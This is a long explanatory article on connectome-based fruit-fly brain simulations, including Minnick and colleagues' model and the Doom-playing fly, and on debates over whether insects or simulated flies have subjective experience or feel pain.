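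Seven pathways passed outright, including sugar driving the proboscis, bitter taste suppressing that response, looming detectors driving the escape neuron called the giant fiber, and a grooming command reaching the front legs. The bitter result is the most persuasive because the team had predicted it would fail. Most of the direct route from the bitter-sensing neurons to the proboscis excites it, but the network suppressed the response.

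Four more pathways passed only partly or with help, and four failed. Pathways that supply at least 2% of their target's input synapses could activate it at some level of stimulation, while seven that supply 0.03% or less could not. The pathway for sensing sugar on the legs was among those that failed, although sugar there makes living flies extend the proboscis.

Some of the test results counted as passes are weaker than they sound. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, the proboscis motor neuron MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second, and it stayed silent when they fired 100 times a second or less. In the 2024 brain model, MN9 fires about 93 times a second for the same 200-per-second input, according to *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026). The model also failed the sugar test when the team gave every neuron a little random background activity, as living neurons have.

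One of the steering neurons, DNa02, met its criterion by raising activity in the leg motor neurons on its own side. In the simulated body, this lengthens the steps on that side and turns the fly away from it. In a living fly, DNa02 shortens those steps and turns the fly toward that side. A silent network can't reproduce this because it has no ongoing activity to reduce. With background activity, DNa02 did lower activity on its own side, but it narrowly missed the team's threshold.

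In a living fly, the giant fiber triggers a jump through a motor neuron that it contacts by both electrical and chemical synapses. The connectome also omits the electrical synapses, and the 13 chemical ones it records have no effect in the model. The pathway worked after the team added a connection on each side by hand.

### Who finds the odor

In the navigation test, 20 simulated flies with different random inputs walked through nine arenas containing 32 odor sources, most of them behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources. With rewired connections they reached 18%, and with the mushroom body removed they reached 11%. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

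The team also recorded the step sizes from each run, then replayed them with the starting direction turned by 30 degrees, ignoring the network. These replays reached an average of 2% of an arena's sources, compared with 94% for flies that started in the same direction with working senses. The fly therefore relies on feedback, as would any device that steers by smell, even one without a brain.

The rewired control is weaker evidence than it seems that the fly's own wiring finds the odor, because rewiring also lowers $v$ in the steering formula. In the intact network $v$ averages 1.41, so when the odor is clearly stronger on one side, the steps on that side shrink to the minimum of 0.3. In the rewired network $v$ is about 0.11, which leaves those steps at 91% of their size, and the fly barely turns. Without a mushroom body $v$ is zero and the odor has no effect on steering.

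Minnick and colleagues tested this by manually fixing $v$ at about its normal value. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body then reached all three every time, and rewired flies averaged 2.55. The authors acknowledge that this does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

Mauricio Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, rebuilt the whole loop from the paper's description and ran it in his own software. The table gives the average number of sources a fly reached, out of 32.

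| Network | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with $v$ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With $v$ fixed, the intact wiring gave no advantage. When Muñoz Arias left the network unchanged and switched off the odor rule instead, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. His rebuild scored lower than the original and missed the accuracy target he had set, so some details must differ. Still, its main result agrees with what Minnick and colleagues found when they fixed $v$ in the smaller arena.

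Signals from the smell receptors pass through several layers of the measured wiring to reach the MBONs, and shuffling those layers in BANC almost abolishes the valence. But the network contributes only a single number, which hardly varied between runs because the intact MBONs fired about 154 spikes per step in all 180 runs. A programmer could replace the network with that fixed number and get the same behavior.

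Muñoz Arias also ran the network without the odor rule, with only descending neurons steering the fly, and it reached 5.0 sources. A replay of the same movements without sensory input did about as well, so the fly was not really following the smell. When he let the motor neurons move the joints directly, the legs never settled into a six-legged walk and the fly tipped over. Short pathways did much better in his tests, producing two responses that depended on the wiring. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis, and pushing a leg joint made the motor neurons resist the push.

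### How dopamine turns approach into avoidance

In a living fly, an odor activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's most numerous neurons. These cells connect to the MBONs. If something harmful happens while the fly smells the odor, certain dopamine neurons release dopamine onto some of those connections, which weakens the ones from active Kenyon cells. When the fly next meets the odor, the MBONs that promote approach respond less, while those that promote avoidance respond much as before, so the fly avoids the odor.

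Minnick and colleagues added this mechanism to 8,377 connections, in parts of the mushroom body that handle learning from harm. Each connection carries a fading trace $E_k$ of its Kenyon cell's recent spikes. In each 50 ms step the program computes

$$E_k \leftarrow \lambda E_k + x_k, \qquad \Delta w_{km} = -\eta\, E_k\, y_m$$

where $x_k$ counts the spikes of Kenyon cell $k$, $y_m$ counts those of MBON $m$, and $w_{km}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The factor $\lambda$, roughly three quarters, makes the trace fade, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The second equation applies only while a reinforcement signal is on. A connection therefore weakens if its Kenyon cell fired recently and its MBON is firing during the signal. (In living flies the weakening doesn't require the MBON to fire. The team checked a version without that condition and reached the same conclusions.)

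The reinforcement signal is a switch in the program that stayed on throughout each six-second training episode while the fly walked toward an odor. Nothing harmed the simulated body, and the network's own dopamine neurons did not have to fire.

Before training, all 20 flies reached the odor source. After six episodes, none did, and half never came closer than about 20 mm. Firing in the MBONs that drive approach had fallen from 103 spikes per step to 37, firing in those that drive avoidance had stayed near 50, and $v$ had dropped from 1.41 to −0.33. One training episode was enough to make $v$ negative.

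However, switching on the reinforcement with no odor present had almost the same effect, and none of those 20 flies reached the source either. The model lost its attraction to odor whether or not an odor was present during training, whereas a living fly learns that a particular smell predicts harm.

The cause is a serious error in how the network represents smells. Any odor activates about 68% of its Kenyon cells, and two unrelated odors strongly activate nearly the same cells. Once the activity starts, it continues even after the receptors stop firing. Kenyon cells therefore fired during training with or without an odor, and their connections weakened either way.

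Minnick and colleagues traced most of this to 105 neurons in the antennal lobe, where smell signals first enter the brain. In living flies, these neurons excite their neighbors largely through electrical synapses. The model includes only their chemical synapses and treats each one as full-strength excitation, creating a self-sustaining loop. The APL neurons, one on each side of the brain, add to the problem. They normally inhibit the Kenyon cells and keep their activity sparse, but software predicted the wrong transmitter for them, so in the model they excite the Kenyon cells. Correcting this lowered the active share only to 42%.

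Reducing the output of the 105 neurons to 15% of its original strength lowered the median active share to about 7%. In this version, learning depended on the odor. All 20 flies that had received reinforcement without an odor still reached the source, while none of the 20 that had received both reinforcement and odor did.

The better learning result needs one adjusted number. The team chose it to match the activity of Kenyon cells in living flies, using a rule they had fixed in advance, and did not tune it to make learning work. Without that adjustment, the title's "untrained" connectome doesn't learn about odors the way a fly does.

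The turn away from the odor also depends on the steering rule. When the team defined valence as the total activity of all MBONs, it could not become negative, and 19 of 20 trained flies still walked to the source. Learning shifts the balance between approach and avoidance in living flies, which is a good biological reason to use that balance instead. Still, the same network with the same weakened connections can appear to have learned or not, depending on how someone reads its output.

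In the simulated body, the flies met only one odor, which drove every smell receptor, so they never had to tell two smells apart. The team tested that separately, using the adjusted network without the body. After moderate training on one odor, the MBONs responded less to it, and their response to an odor that used entirely different receptor types fell 13% as much. For an odor that shared three of its five receptor types with the trained one, the response fell 70% as much. Living flies also generalize more between similar smells.

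### The Doom fly

The public experiments of September 2026 used a different connectome. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), a preprint, describes a map of 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The journal version appeared on September 3, 2026, and Google, which had helped build the map, publicized it widely. AI coding tools had made it easy to turn such a map into a running program. Within weeks, *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) counted hundreds of demonstrations.

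The best known is Doomfly, by Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, Oklahoma. It connects the male connectome to Doom, a 1993 shooting game. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 neurons that detect brightness and 811 that detect color. Activity spreads through the network, and the program converts it into turning, moving forward or shooting.

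When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that this pulse changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto an output neuron called MBON11. MBON11 is one of the cell types whose inputs Minnick and colleagues weakened in their own model.

News reports disagree about what triggers the pulse. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, says the fly receives it when it kills an enemy, as encouragement to kill again. Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) says it follows damage. Wormuth's post, which Gizmodo (2026) reproduced, also says it follows damage and calls the pulse "reinforcement", which can mean either reward or punishment. His account is the best evidence, and it fits the PPL101 neurons' role in learning from harm.

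The model doesn't seem to have learned much from the pulses. After thousands of rounds it still could not survive the game, Infobae reported. Wormuth warned that he had no proof of learning and that an earlier version had failed tests of conditioning, according to PlayGround.ru. In psychology, a punishment is a consequence that makes the behavior before it less frequent, and nobody has shown that the pulses do this.

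Wormuth also gave a simulated fly $100 in bitcoin to trade. Infobae's *Una copia digital del cerebro de una mosca ya juega Doom* (2026) reports that gains activate 15 reward-related neurons and losses activate two associated with unpleasant stimuli. The fly has no use for money, so a loss acts as a punishment signal only because Wormuth wrote a rule linking losses to those two neurons.

### A teaching signal without an injury

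In living flies, neurons like PPL101 help the animal learn what to avoid. In the usual experiment, researchers give flies an electric shock while exposing them to an odor, and the flies later avoid that odor. Activating the right dopamine neurons can replace the shock. In *Writing memories with light-addressable reinforcement circuitry* (2009), Adam Claridge-Chang and colleagues activated these neurons with light, and the flies learned to avoid an odor without a shock.

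This makes the Doom fly's pulse more than an arbitrary label, because it stimulates the model's version of a cell type that carries a teaching signal in real flies. But in the experiment with light, activating the neurons may have felt bad to the flies, or it may have written the memory directly without any bad feeling. The flies would avoid the odor in both cases. If we can't tell which happened in a living animal, the same kind of signal in a simulation can hardly show whether the simulated fly feels anything bad.

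Besides activating a fly's dopamine neurons, an electric shock also stimulates sensory neurons in the body, interrupts what the fly is doing and may injure it. In Doomfly, the damage is a change to a number in the game, which the program converts into a pulse, so the simulated fly has no wound to protect or recover from.

Doomfly also has no bodily needs, so it never gets hungry. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* (Meschi, Duquenoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that hunger inhibits the dopamine neurons that teach flies to avoid things, which lets the flies act on memories of food. It also reports that stronger input to those neurons compensates, so a hungry fly can still learn about harm. In a living fly, the teaching signal is therefore part of a system that weighs danger against the need to eat, while Doomfly's pulse represents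 only damage.

Dopamine doesn't always signal harm, either. In *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila*, Otto, Pleijzier and colleagues (2020) found separate subtypes of dopamine neuron for learning about sugar and for unlearning a bad association. What a fly learns from a pulse of dopamine depends on which connections the dopamine reaches and what those connections do for the fly. In Doomfly, Wormuth decided which activity makes the character turn or shoot, so weakening the inputs to MBON11 may have nothing to do with avoiding the next bullet.

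The altered connections last after the pulse. They are a memory in the minimal sense that past events change later activity. Minnick's trained flies also have this kind of memory, and theirs clearly changes their behavior. But an animal can remember that an odor once came with a shock without being in pain now, so tests for pain in animals look for signs beyond learned avoidance, such as care for a wound.

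Someone could still hold that a bad feeling is just a signal that makes a system less likely to repeat what it just did. On that view, Minnick's flies might have bad feelings, and so would any program that lowers the odds of a move after losing a game. Most people who worry about the virtual flies probably don't hold this view, because they worry about the fly playing Doom but not about chess programs that learn from losing.

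### The worry about torture, and Mineault's reply

Some people became uneasy as the demonstrations spread. In his newsletter, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault recounts that one Reddit user suggested people were torturing the virtual fly (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Webb wrote that the experiments gave him a nagging sense of wrongness, although he thought the connectome was unlikely to be sentient. A developer who felt sorry for the flies built them a heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026).

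Qubit says that no conscious being suffers in these projects, partly because a connectome is a map of connections and not a recording of a working brain. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* compares it to a subway map, which shows the stations but not who is riding or what they feel. The comparison fits the data file, but it doesn't address the worry about Doomfly, a running program that uses the map to calculate changing activity. Both outlets make the better argument that the developers invent the rules that turn a game into sensation and neural activity into movement.

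Mineault writes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He looked for the demonstrations' source code and found that most of them lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said that the fly was overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome itself, until the fly does the task. Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in those cases.

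His other reason is that a connectome leaves out a lot, including the exact strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of the neurons. Wormuth also doubts that the simulation is conscious. "I don't believe that's happening," he told the New York Times, though he thought the question was worth considering because people may one day simulate a human brain.

Mineault's technical points are strong evidence that nobody has uploaded a fly. They also remove the most intuitive reason to think these virtual flies feel anything, which is that they seem to be flies reacting to their situation. For example, if the song is built into the trained parts, the fly isn't struggling to keep up with it.

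They are weaker support for the claim that no virtual fly brain is conscious. That claim also requires assuming that consciousness depends on something these models leave out, such as the chemistry of the synapses or the electrical properties of the neurons. The assumption may well be right, but reading the source code can't establish it. The model by Minnick and colleagues has a closed loop and no trained interface, so the only one of Mineault's reasons that applies to it is the gaps in the connectome.

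## The midbrain argument for insect experience

It is hard to judge whether a simulated fly lacks something essential without some idea of what gives a living fly experience, if anything does. In 2016 the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron proposed an answer in the journal PNAS. They reasoned mainly from the organization of the insect brain:

1. In vertebrates, structures in and around the midbrain combine information about the moving body, its surroundings and its needs into one model. A brain that does this has the capacity for subjective experience.
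2. The insect brain builds the same kind of model.
3. So insects also have the capacity for subjective experience.

The midbrain lies deep beneath the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain on which most theories of human consciousness focus. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, use "subjective experience" to mean bare awareness of the world, without reflection on being aware. Such awareness is sentience only in the broad sense.

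Klein and Barron left pain out of their original argument. When commentators raised it, *Insect consciousness* (Klein and Barron, 2016) replied that insects obviously feel pain in a basic sense, as a sensation that goes with protecting an injured body. The paper groups pain with hunger and thirst, but this comparison supports the claim only if insects feel anything at all.

### Brains without a cortex

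The claim about the midbrain comes from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that a system running from the roof of the midbrain to the structures just above it turns the brain's many parallel signals into one coherent course of behavior. In mammals the cortex greatly enriches what the animal is conscious of, but Merker argued that the older system still works without it.

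Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which mammals continued to behave in goal-directed ways after researchers removed their cortex. The rest comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which a stroke before birth, or some other early damage, destroys nearly all of the cortex and fluid fills the space. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that Merker spent a week in Florida with several of their families, observing children aged one to five who were missing roughly 80% of their brains. The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* says that such children sleep and wake, respond to some features of their surroundings, and express emotions and preferences.

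Klein and Barron also note that many general anesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and that renewed activity there predicts when a patient will emerge from anesthesia or a coma. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, such as sight, but they find no part of the cortex that is reliably necessary for being conscious at all. They conclude that the midbrain and neighboring structures provide the capacity for experience, while the cortex contributes a great deal to its contents.

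When an animal turns left, the visual scene slides to the right across its eyes, just as it would if the world had turned and the animal had stayed still. The animal has to tell these cases apart, and biologists call this the reafference problem. Each sense could solve it separately, but combining the senses and solving it once takes less processing and is more accurate. In mammals, the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain, does this by bringing together vision, hearing, touch and information about the body's own movement.

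Nearby structures add information about the animal's needs and what it has learned, and possible actions then compete for control of the body. The result is a model of the world from the animal's own position, weighted by its current needs. On Merker's theory, this perspective makes experience possible.

Klein and Barron match each of these jobs to a part of the insect brain:

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
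|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body in its surroundings | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Tracking needs such as hunger | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Learning what matters from experience | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Settling the competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, the large region connecting the others |

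Jonathan Birch's *The search for invertebrate consciousness* classes the midbrain argument as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory. Without Merker's theory, a resemblance between the central complex and the superior colliculus would show only that flies and mammals navigate in similar ways.

The theory also excludes many animals. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but each sense organ steers its own part of the body, so no single model exists. The nematode *C. elegans* has a centralized nervous system and can learn, but it can't locate itself or the objects around it. When it is hungry it searches at random, whereas a hungry bee flies to where it found food before. Klein and Barron conclude that the nematode experiences nothing. If they are right, the digital sphinx walked like a fly using the connectome of an animal that has no experience.

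### The ring that tracks a fly's heading

The best-understood part of the fly's model is its heading signal, which works like a compass. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded it in flies walking on a ball. The neurons form a ring in the central complex, and at any moment one patch of the ring, called a bump, is active. As the fly turns, the bump moves around the ring by the same angle.

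The bump follows visual landmarks, but Klein and Barron (2025) point out in *Phenomenal interface theory* that an insect can keep its heading signal when it temporarily loses sight of whatever it was steering by. The ring must therefore store the heading and update it using information about the fly's own movements.

Theorists explain the storage with a model called a ring attractor. In a simple version, neuron $i$ has a firing rate $r_i$ and a preferred heading $\theta_i$, and there are $N$ neurons evenly spaced around the ring:

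$$\tau \frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \left[\, b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\big(J_1\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) - J_0\big)\, r_j \right]_+$$

Here $\tau$ sets how fast the rates change, $b$ is a constant background input, and the bracket with a plus sign equals zero when its contents are negative. The cosine term makes neurons with similar preferred headings excite one another and those on opposite sides of the ring inhibit one another. $J_0$ adds inhibition everywhere. If $J_1$ is greater than 2, an even spread of activity is unstable and gathers into a single bump.

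The equation depends only on the differences between headings, so the bump can rest anywhere on the ring. It stays where the last input left it, so the ring stores a direction. Additional neurons connect each position to its neighbors and make the bump follow the fly's turns. Each turn activates the connections that push the bump in the corresponding direction, clockwise or counterclockwise.

Minnick and colleagues cite a spiking model of this circuit, built from the known cell types of one part of the central complex. The model reproduced the ring's behavior over a wide range of settings, so the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on finely tuned values. The central complex does more than keep a heading. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) link its recurrent circuits, in which signals loop back to where they started, to directed walking, sleep and navigation that depends on experience.

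The heading signal is good evidence that a fly's brain represents the animal's relation to its surroundings and corrects for the animal's own movement. It is weak evidence of experience on its own, because the ring holds a single angle, which a phone also tracks with a gyroscope and a magnetometer. In Klein and Barron's view, experience requires the brain to combine the heading with needs, memories and possible actions.

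### Is the midbrain enough?

The argument's weakest point is probably its claim about vertebrates. In a letter to PNAS, *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016) questioned whether the midbrain suffices for experience and whether it builds a representation that drives behavior.

Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues Zalucki and Brown later argued in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) that if the superior colliculus generated visual experience, losing it should leave an animal blind. They note that removing it from rodents and primates has only modest effects on vision. Damage to the primary visual cortex, by contrast, makes people blind, and damage to certain areas beyond it impairs their experience of color.

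Klein and Barron had already answered a similar objection by distinguishing the capacity for experience from its contents. They expect damage to the visual cortex to remove visual experience, because the cortex shapes what people are aware of, but to leave the capacity for awareness intact. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because any loss of a particular kind of experience counts as a change in contents. Klein and Barron also allow that cortical damage might end all experience, but say that it would do so only through its effects on deeper structures.

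The children with hydranencephaly are the most striking evidence for Merker's theory, and the hardest to interpret. Key and colleagues point out that Merker described remnants of cortex in such children. A young cortex can also reorganize substantially after injury, so the remnants may do more than their size suggests. Merker recorded impressions of five children without measuring how much cortex each had left or testing their senses systematically.

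The two sides even disagree about how long these children live. Key and colleagues write that most die in infancy. Aleman (2014), which Merker co-wrote, reports robust evidence of long survival and concludes that caregivers should expect the children to live. Long survival would give researchers more time to run the missing tests, though it wouldn't show that the children feel anything.

Since the children can't speak, those who think they feel something have to rely on their behavior. The blog post on hydranencephaly suggests also checking whether their sleep alternates between phases like those of dreaming and dreamless sleep, which would count as evidence of experience. This marker would be useful, but someone who doubts that a smile shows feeling could also doubt that a sleep phase does.

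This disagreement is much older than Merker's theory. Key and colleagues recount how the 19th-century physiologist Eduard Pflüger pulled the paw of a headless frog. The frog hid the paw under its belly and crouched, which Pflüger interpreted as fear. His contemporary Friedrich Goltz drew the opposite conclusion from frogs without forebrains. Goltz thought that a failure to respond might suggest an animal feels nothing, but that a response doesn't establish that it feels something.

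Key and colleagues side with Goltz, and they rely on evidence from people, who can report what they feel. Awake patients have described the sensations they felt when surgeons stimulated their cortex, and soldiers with shrapnel wounds to the cortex have reported losing particular feelings. This is much better evidence about human experience than any evidence from frogs, but it is biased because speech also depends on the cortex. If some experience survived the loss of the cortex, the person would be unable to say so.

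The evidence from anesthesia is contested too. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson objected that two studies Klein and Barron cite also mention the cortex, and that one of them calls minimal cortical activity necessary for consciousness. Klein and Barron quoted more of the passage, which says that only minimal cortical activity is needed at first and that a conscious state emerges before the cortex fully recovers. The passage supports them on timing, but it doesn't show that a person could wake with no cortical activity at all.

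### The cost of retreating to a capacity

Critics often state the argument more strongly than Klein and Barron do. In a commentary, the philosopher Christopher Hill attributes to them the premise that certain midbrain activity is sufficient for subjective experience in people. They reply that, strictly speaking, they claim only that midbrain structures support the capacity for experience. Whether a brain uses that capacity may depend on many other structures.

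This is easier to defend but supports less. If a human midbrain needs some help from the cortex before any experience occurs, a fly might have the capacity for experience but never experience anything, unless another part of its brain supplies that help. Klein and Barron could point to the insect's sensory lobes, which process vision and smell before passing signals on, but they would have to show that those lobes contribute whatever the cortex contributes in people.

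Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who mostly support the conclusion about insects, suggest modifying Merker's theory to allow that the cortex may have taken over work that deeper structures did in earlier vertebrates. The effects of losing the cortex in a mammal would then be weak evidence about an animal whose ancestors never had one, so much of the evidence from human brain damage would not count against the conclusion about insects. The change also weakens Merker's best argument, because the human midbrain may no longer be enough for experience.

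Klein and Barron acknowledge that most scientific theories of human consciousness appeal to the cortex, openly or tacitly. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to many specialized systems, and recent versions locate the broadcasting in the cortex. A fly has no cortex, but it could have a workspace if broadcasting is what matters. In *Consciousness as integrated perception, motivation, cognition, and action*, Shanahan (2016) argues that the core of the theory is compatible with Klein and Barron's view.

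A reader who favors a cortical theory can still accept that flies might feel something, if the theory requires something the cortex does rather than the cortex itself. Scientists haven't settled which of the cortex's activities matters.

### Does the insect brain do the same job?

Merker initially doubted that insects qualified. In 2007 he cited an older account of the insect nervous system, which drew on the design of a walking robot. In that account, the head gathers sensory information and local centers along the body select the actions. Klein and Barron call it outdated because small, chemically specific lesions near the central complex can eliminate an insect's voluntary movement while leaving the local centers in place. By the 2016 commentaries, Merker broadly agreed with them.

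Other biologists worried that insect brains are too small. A honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, a mouse's about 68 million and a person's about 86 billion. Klein and Barron answer that the number of neurons matters only if a small brain can't perform the necessary functions, and that insects use a few neurons for tasks that take large brain regions in vertebrates. The heading ring, for example, needs only a few dozen cells to store a direction.

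The biologist Shelley Adamo (2016) made a different objection in a letter to PNAS, *Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?* She accepts that bees form neural simulations of their surroundings but sees no reason to call this ability consciousness. According to an online abstract of the letter, some autonomous robots would be conscious by the same definition, although even AI researchers don't regard them as conscious.

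Klein and Barron (2016), in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, object that this misreads them, because they don't simply define experience as integrated processing. Their point about definitions is fair, since they treat the connection between the two as an empirical hypothesis and cite Merker's evidence for it. But their argument then depends on that evidence, and anyone who finds it unconvincing will see only navigation in the bee, not experience.

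Key proposes a stricter requirement. The first version, in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), called for networks that observe the brain's own sensory processing. Klein and Barron replied that this comes close to placing a second brain inside the first to watch it. They added that if Key meant only circuits that summarize sensory signals or feed back on them, insects have those.

The 2021 version is more precise. Suppose heat on a fly's leg produces a signal $S$, and a pathway in the nervous system turns it into an output $R$. Key and colleagues require two further circuits, which they call forward models:

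$$\hat{R}_1 = f_1(S), \qquad \hat{R}_2 = f_2(S, G)$$

The circuit $f_1$ receives a copy of the signal and predicts the pathway's output. A separate region compares the prediction with the real output, and the difference, $R - \hat{R}_1$, corrects future predictions. The circuit $f_2$ then uses signals $G$ from the rest of the brain to predict what $f_1$ will predict, and broadcasts the result widely. Key and colleagues reason that a brain is aware of its own processing only if it can predict that processing. They find that the fruit fly lacks the connections for this hierarchy and conclude that it can't feel pain.

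They present the hierarchy as necessary for experience but decline to say what else would make its predictions conscious. They say they aim to rebut people who claim to have enough evidence of insect experience, and they don't claim to have proved its absence. These concessions are appropriate. Many readers will accept that a brain needs information about its own states to feel, but not that it needs exactly two stacked predictors.

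Living insects do make some predictions of the kind that $f_1$ makes. A turning fly uses a copy of its motor command to cancel the visual motion that the turn will cause, and neurons in a dragonfly's visual system respond more strongly where a moving target is about to be. These examples concern movement and vision, so they don't show that insects have the second tier or that flies predict their responses to injury. Key and colleagues published their analysis three years before the map of the whole adult fly brain, and someone could now search that map for the missing circuits. A programmer could build both tiers into a virtual fly fairly easily, and by Key and colleagues' account it might still feel nothing.

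### A new version of the theory

In November 2025 Klein and Barron admitted that their earlier work had relied on "a loose generalization of Merker's claims" and offered a more abstract theory. It concerns decision problems like that of a foraging bee, which has to weigh nectar against pollen, both against the danger from predators, and all of these against the energy needed to fly home.

A simple animal that gives each goal a fixed weight and adds up the results can choose badly. Suppose a bee has three options, with invented scores for food and safety: an exposed flower scores 10 and 0, staying at home scores 0 and 10, and a sheltered flower scores 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the sheltered flower always scores 4, and one of the other options always scores at least 5. The bee would never choose the sheltered flower, although a bee that needs some food and some safety often should.

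Klein and Barron propose that the brain first puts its information into a common form. A process they call the phenomenal interface, written $\pi$, takes in what the senses detect, how the body is moving, what the animal needs and what it has learned. For each possible action, it produces a list of expected values, such as the food and safety in the example. Other circuits then choose among the actions. In insects, the central complex and mushroom bodies carry out $\pi$ together.

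This version needs only a representation of the world "from here", rather than anything like a map of the body in its surroundings, which Merker sometimes seemed to suggest. That removes one difficulty with the original analogy, which was that a ring that stores a heading is much simpler than the superior colliculus. But it doesn't strengthen the case that flies have experience, because Klein and Barron openly start by assuming that activity in structures of this kind is sufficient for consciousness.

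In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, published the same day, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about theory. They review evidence on emotions, attention, prediction and sleep in insects, but note that researchers still don't agree on which combination of brain functions produces consciousness, even in people.

### What the argument implies for a simulated fly

Klein and Barron wrote in 2016 that, as far as they knew, "all currently existing man-made artifacts" fall below the line for experience. In their more detailed 2025 paper, they exclude room-cleaning robots, which move, locate themselves and map their surroundings, because these robots probably don't solve those problems the way $\pi$ does. They also doubt that current deep reinforcement learning systems qualify, since their networks mostly pass signals in one direction.

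Yet they don't restrict $\pi$ to living tissue. They say that whether any non-biological system carries out $\pi$ is an open, empirical question, and warn that perhaps none does. They don't discuss simulations built from connectomes, which seem better candidates than a cleaning robot. If what matters is how a system solves the problem, a model that copies an insect's wiring might solve it the way the insect does.

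The fly built by Minnick and colleagues comes closest in one respect, because its mushroom body gives odors a value that simulated punishment can change. According to Klein and Barron, a living insect steers by combining this learned value with the central complex's representation of where things are. In the simulation, however, the steering formula fills the central complex's role in the theory, using the odor's direction taken straight from the arena.

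Stimulating the central complex had little effect on the rest of the network. Minnick and colleagues divided the network into 24 regions, drove each one at 40 spikes a second and recorded which others responded. Seven regions evoked no response in any other, and three of those seven make up much of the central complex. Between 71% and 100% of the synapses from these three onto other regions come from neurons modeled as inhibitory. Their inhibition had no effect because the rest of the network was already silent.

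This result reflects the silent model more than the central complex. In a living brain, where neurons fire continually, the same inhibitory outputs could strongly affect other regions. The ring equation has a related problem. If the background input $b$ is zero and every neuron is silent, the ring stays silent and forms no bump until something stimulates it.

Stimulating the fan-shaped body, another part of the central complex, produced one of the strongest responses on the map, but that response was in the neighboring noduli, which also belong to the central complex. Stimulating PFL3 neurons, which carry the central complex's steering output, did raise activity in the leg motor neurons on the stimulated side, and this effect disappeared in the rewired control. The model therefore contains a route from the central complex to the legs, but stimulating it turns the simulated body the wrong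 way, as stimulating DNa02 does.

None of the team's 15 pathway tests measures whether the ring tracks a heading. The model would have trouble tracking one, because its only sensory inputs are odors and approaching objects. The network receives no direct signal of how the legs are moving or how far the body has turned. At most, copies of its own motor commands might reach the central complex through the measured wiring.

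Eon's fly doesn't learn, has almost no hunger and makes little use of vision, so it has less of what the theory requires. FlyGM receives far more information about its own movement, and its network keeps a state from one step to the next, so the objection that signals pass in only one direction doesn't apply. But a program gives it the path to follow. It has no needs to weigh and doesn't choose between goals.

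So none of these simulations appears to have the integrated model that Klein and Barron think experience requires. If they are right, this is a more specific reason to think the current virtual flies feel nothing than the complaint that a connectome leaves things out. It would be hard to turn into a definite test, because Klein and Barron call $\pi$, the process a test would have to look for, "as yet unknown".

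A better simulation could still provide evidence about living flies. Suppose researchers gave an untrained connectome realistic background activity and signals from its moving body, and a bump formed and followed the fly's turns. Suppose the network then combined that heading with hunger and learned value to choose where to go, without relying on an outside formula. This would be good evidence that the fly's wiring builds the kind of model Klein and Barron describe. They have called for more computational modeling of animal brains.

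The simulation would not help settle the dispute about the midbrain. It could show that a fly's brain does the same job as the vertebrate midbrain, but not that doing this job is enough for a person, or a fly, to feel something.

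## Injured flies and the evidence for insect pain

Klein and Barron argue that insects have bare awareness, which a fly could have without ever feeling pain. Most of the evidence on pain comes from other research, in which biologists injure insects, or expose them to heat and shocks, and record how their behavior changes.

### Flies that lost a leg

In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how flies respond to heat after a serious injury. They put ten flies at a time in a flat, clear chamber on a hot plate, raised the temperature in steps from 25°C to 42°C, and counted jumps on video without knowing which flies they had injured. Healthy flies rarely jumped at 38°C or below. At 42°C, which can kill a fly within minutes, they each jumped about three times a minute.

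The team then amputated the right middle leg of other flies at the femur and tested them over the next three weeks. The paper's title refers to nerve injury, but the researchers cut through the whole leg, including the nerve.

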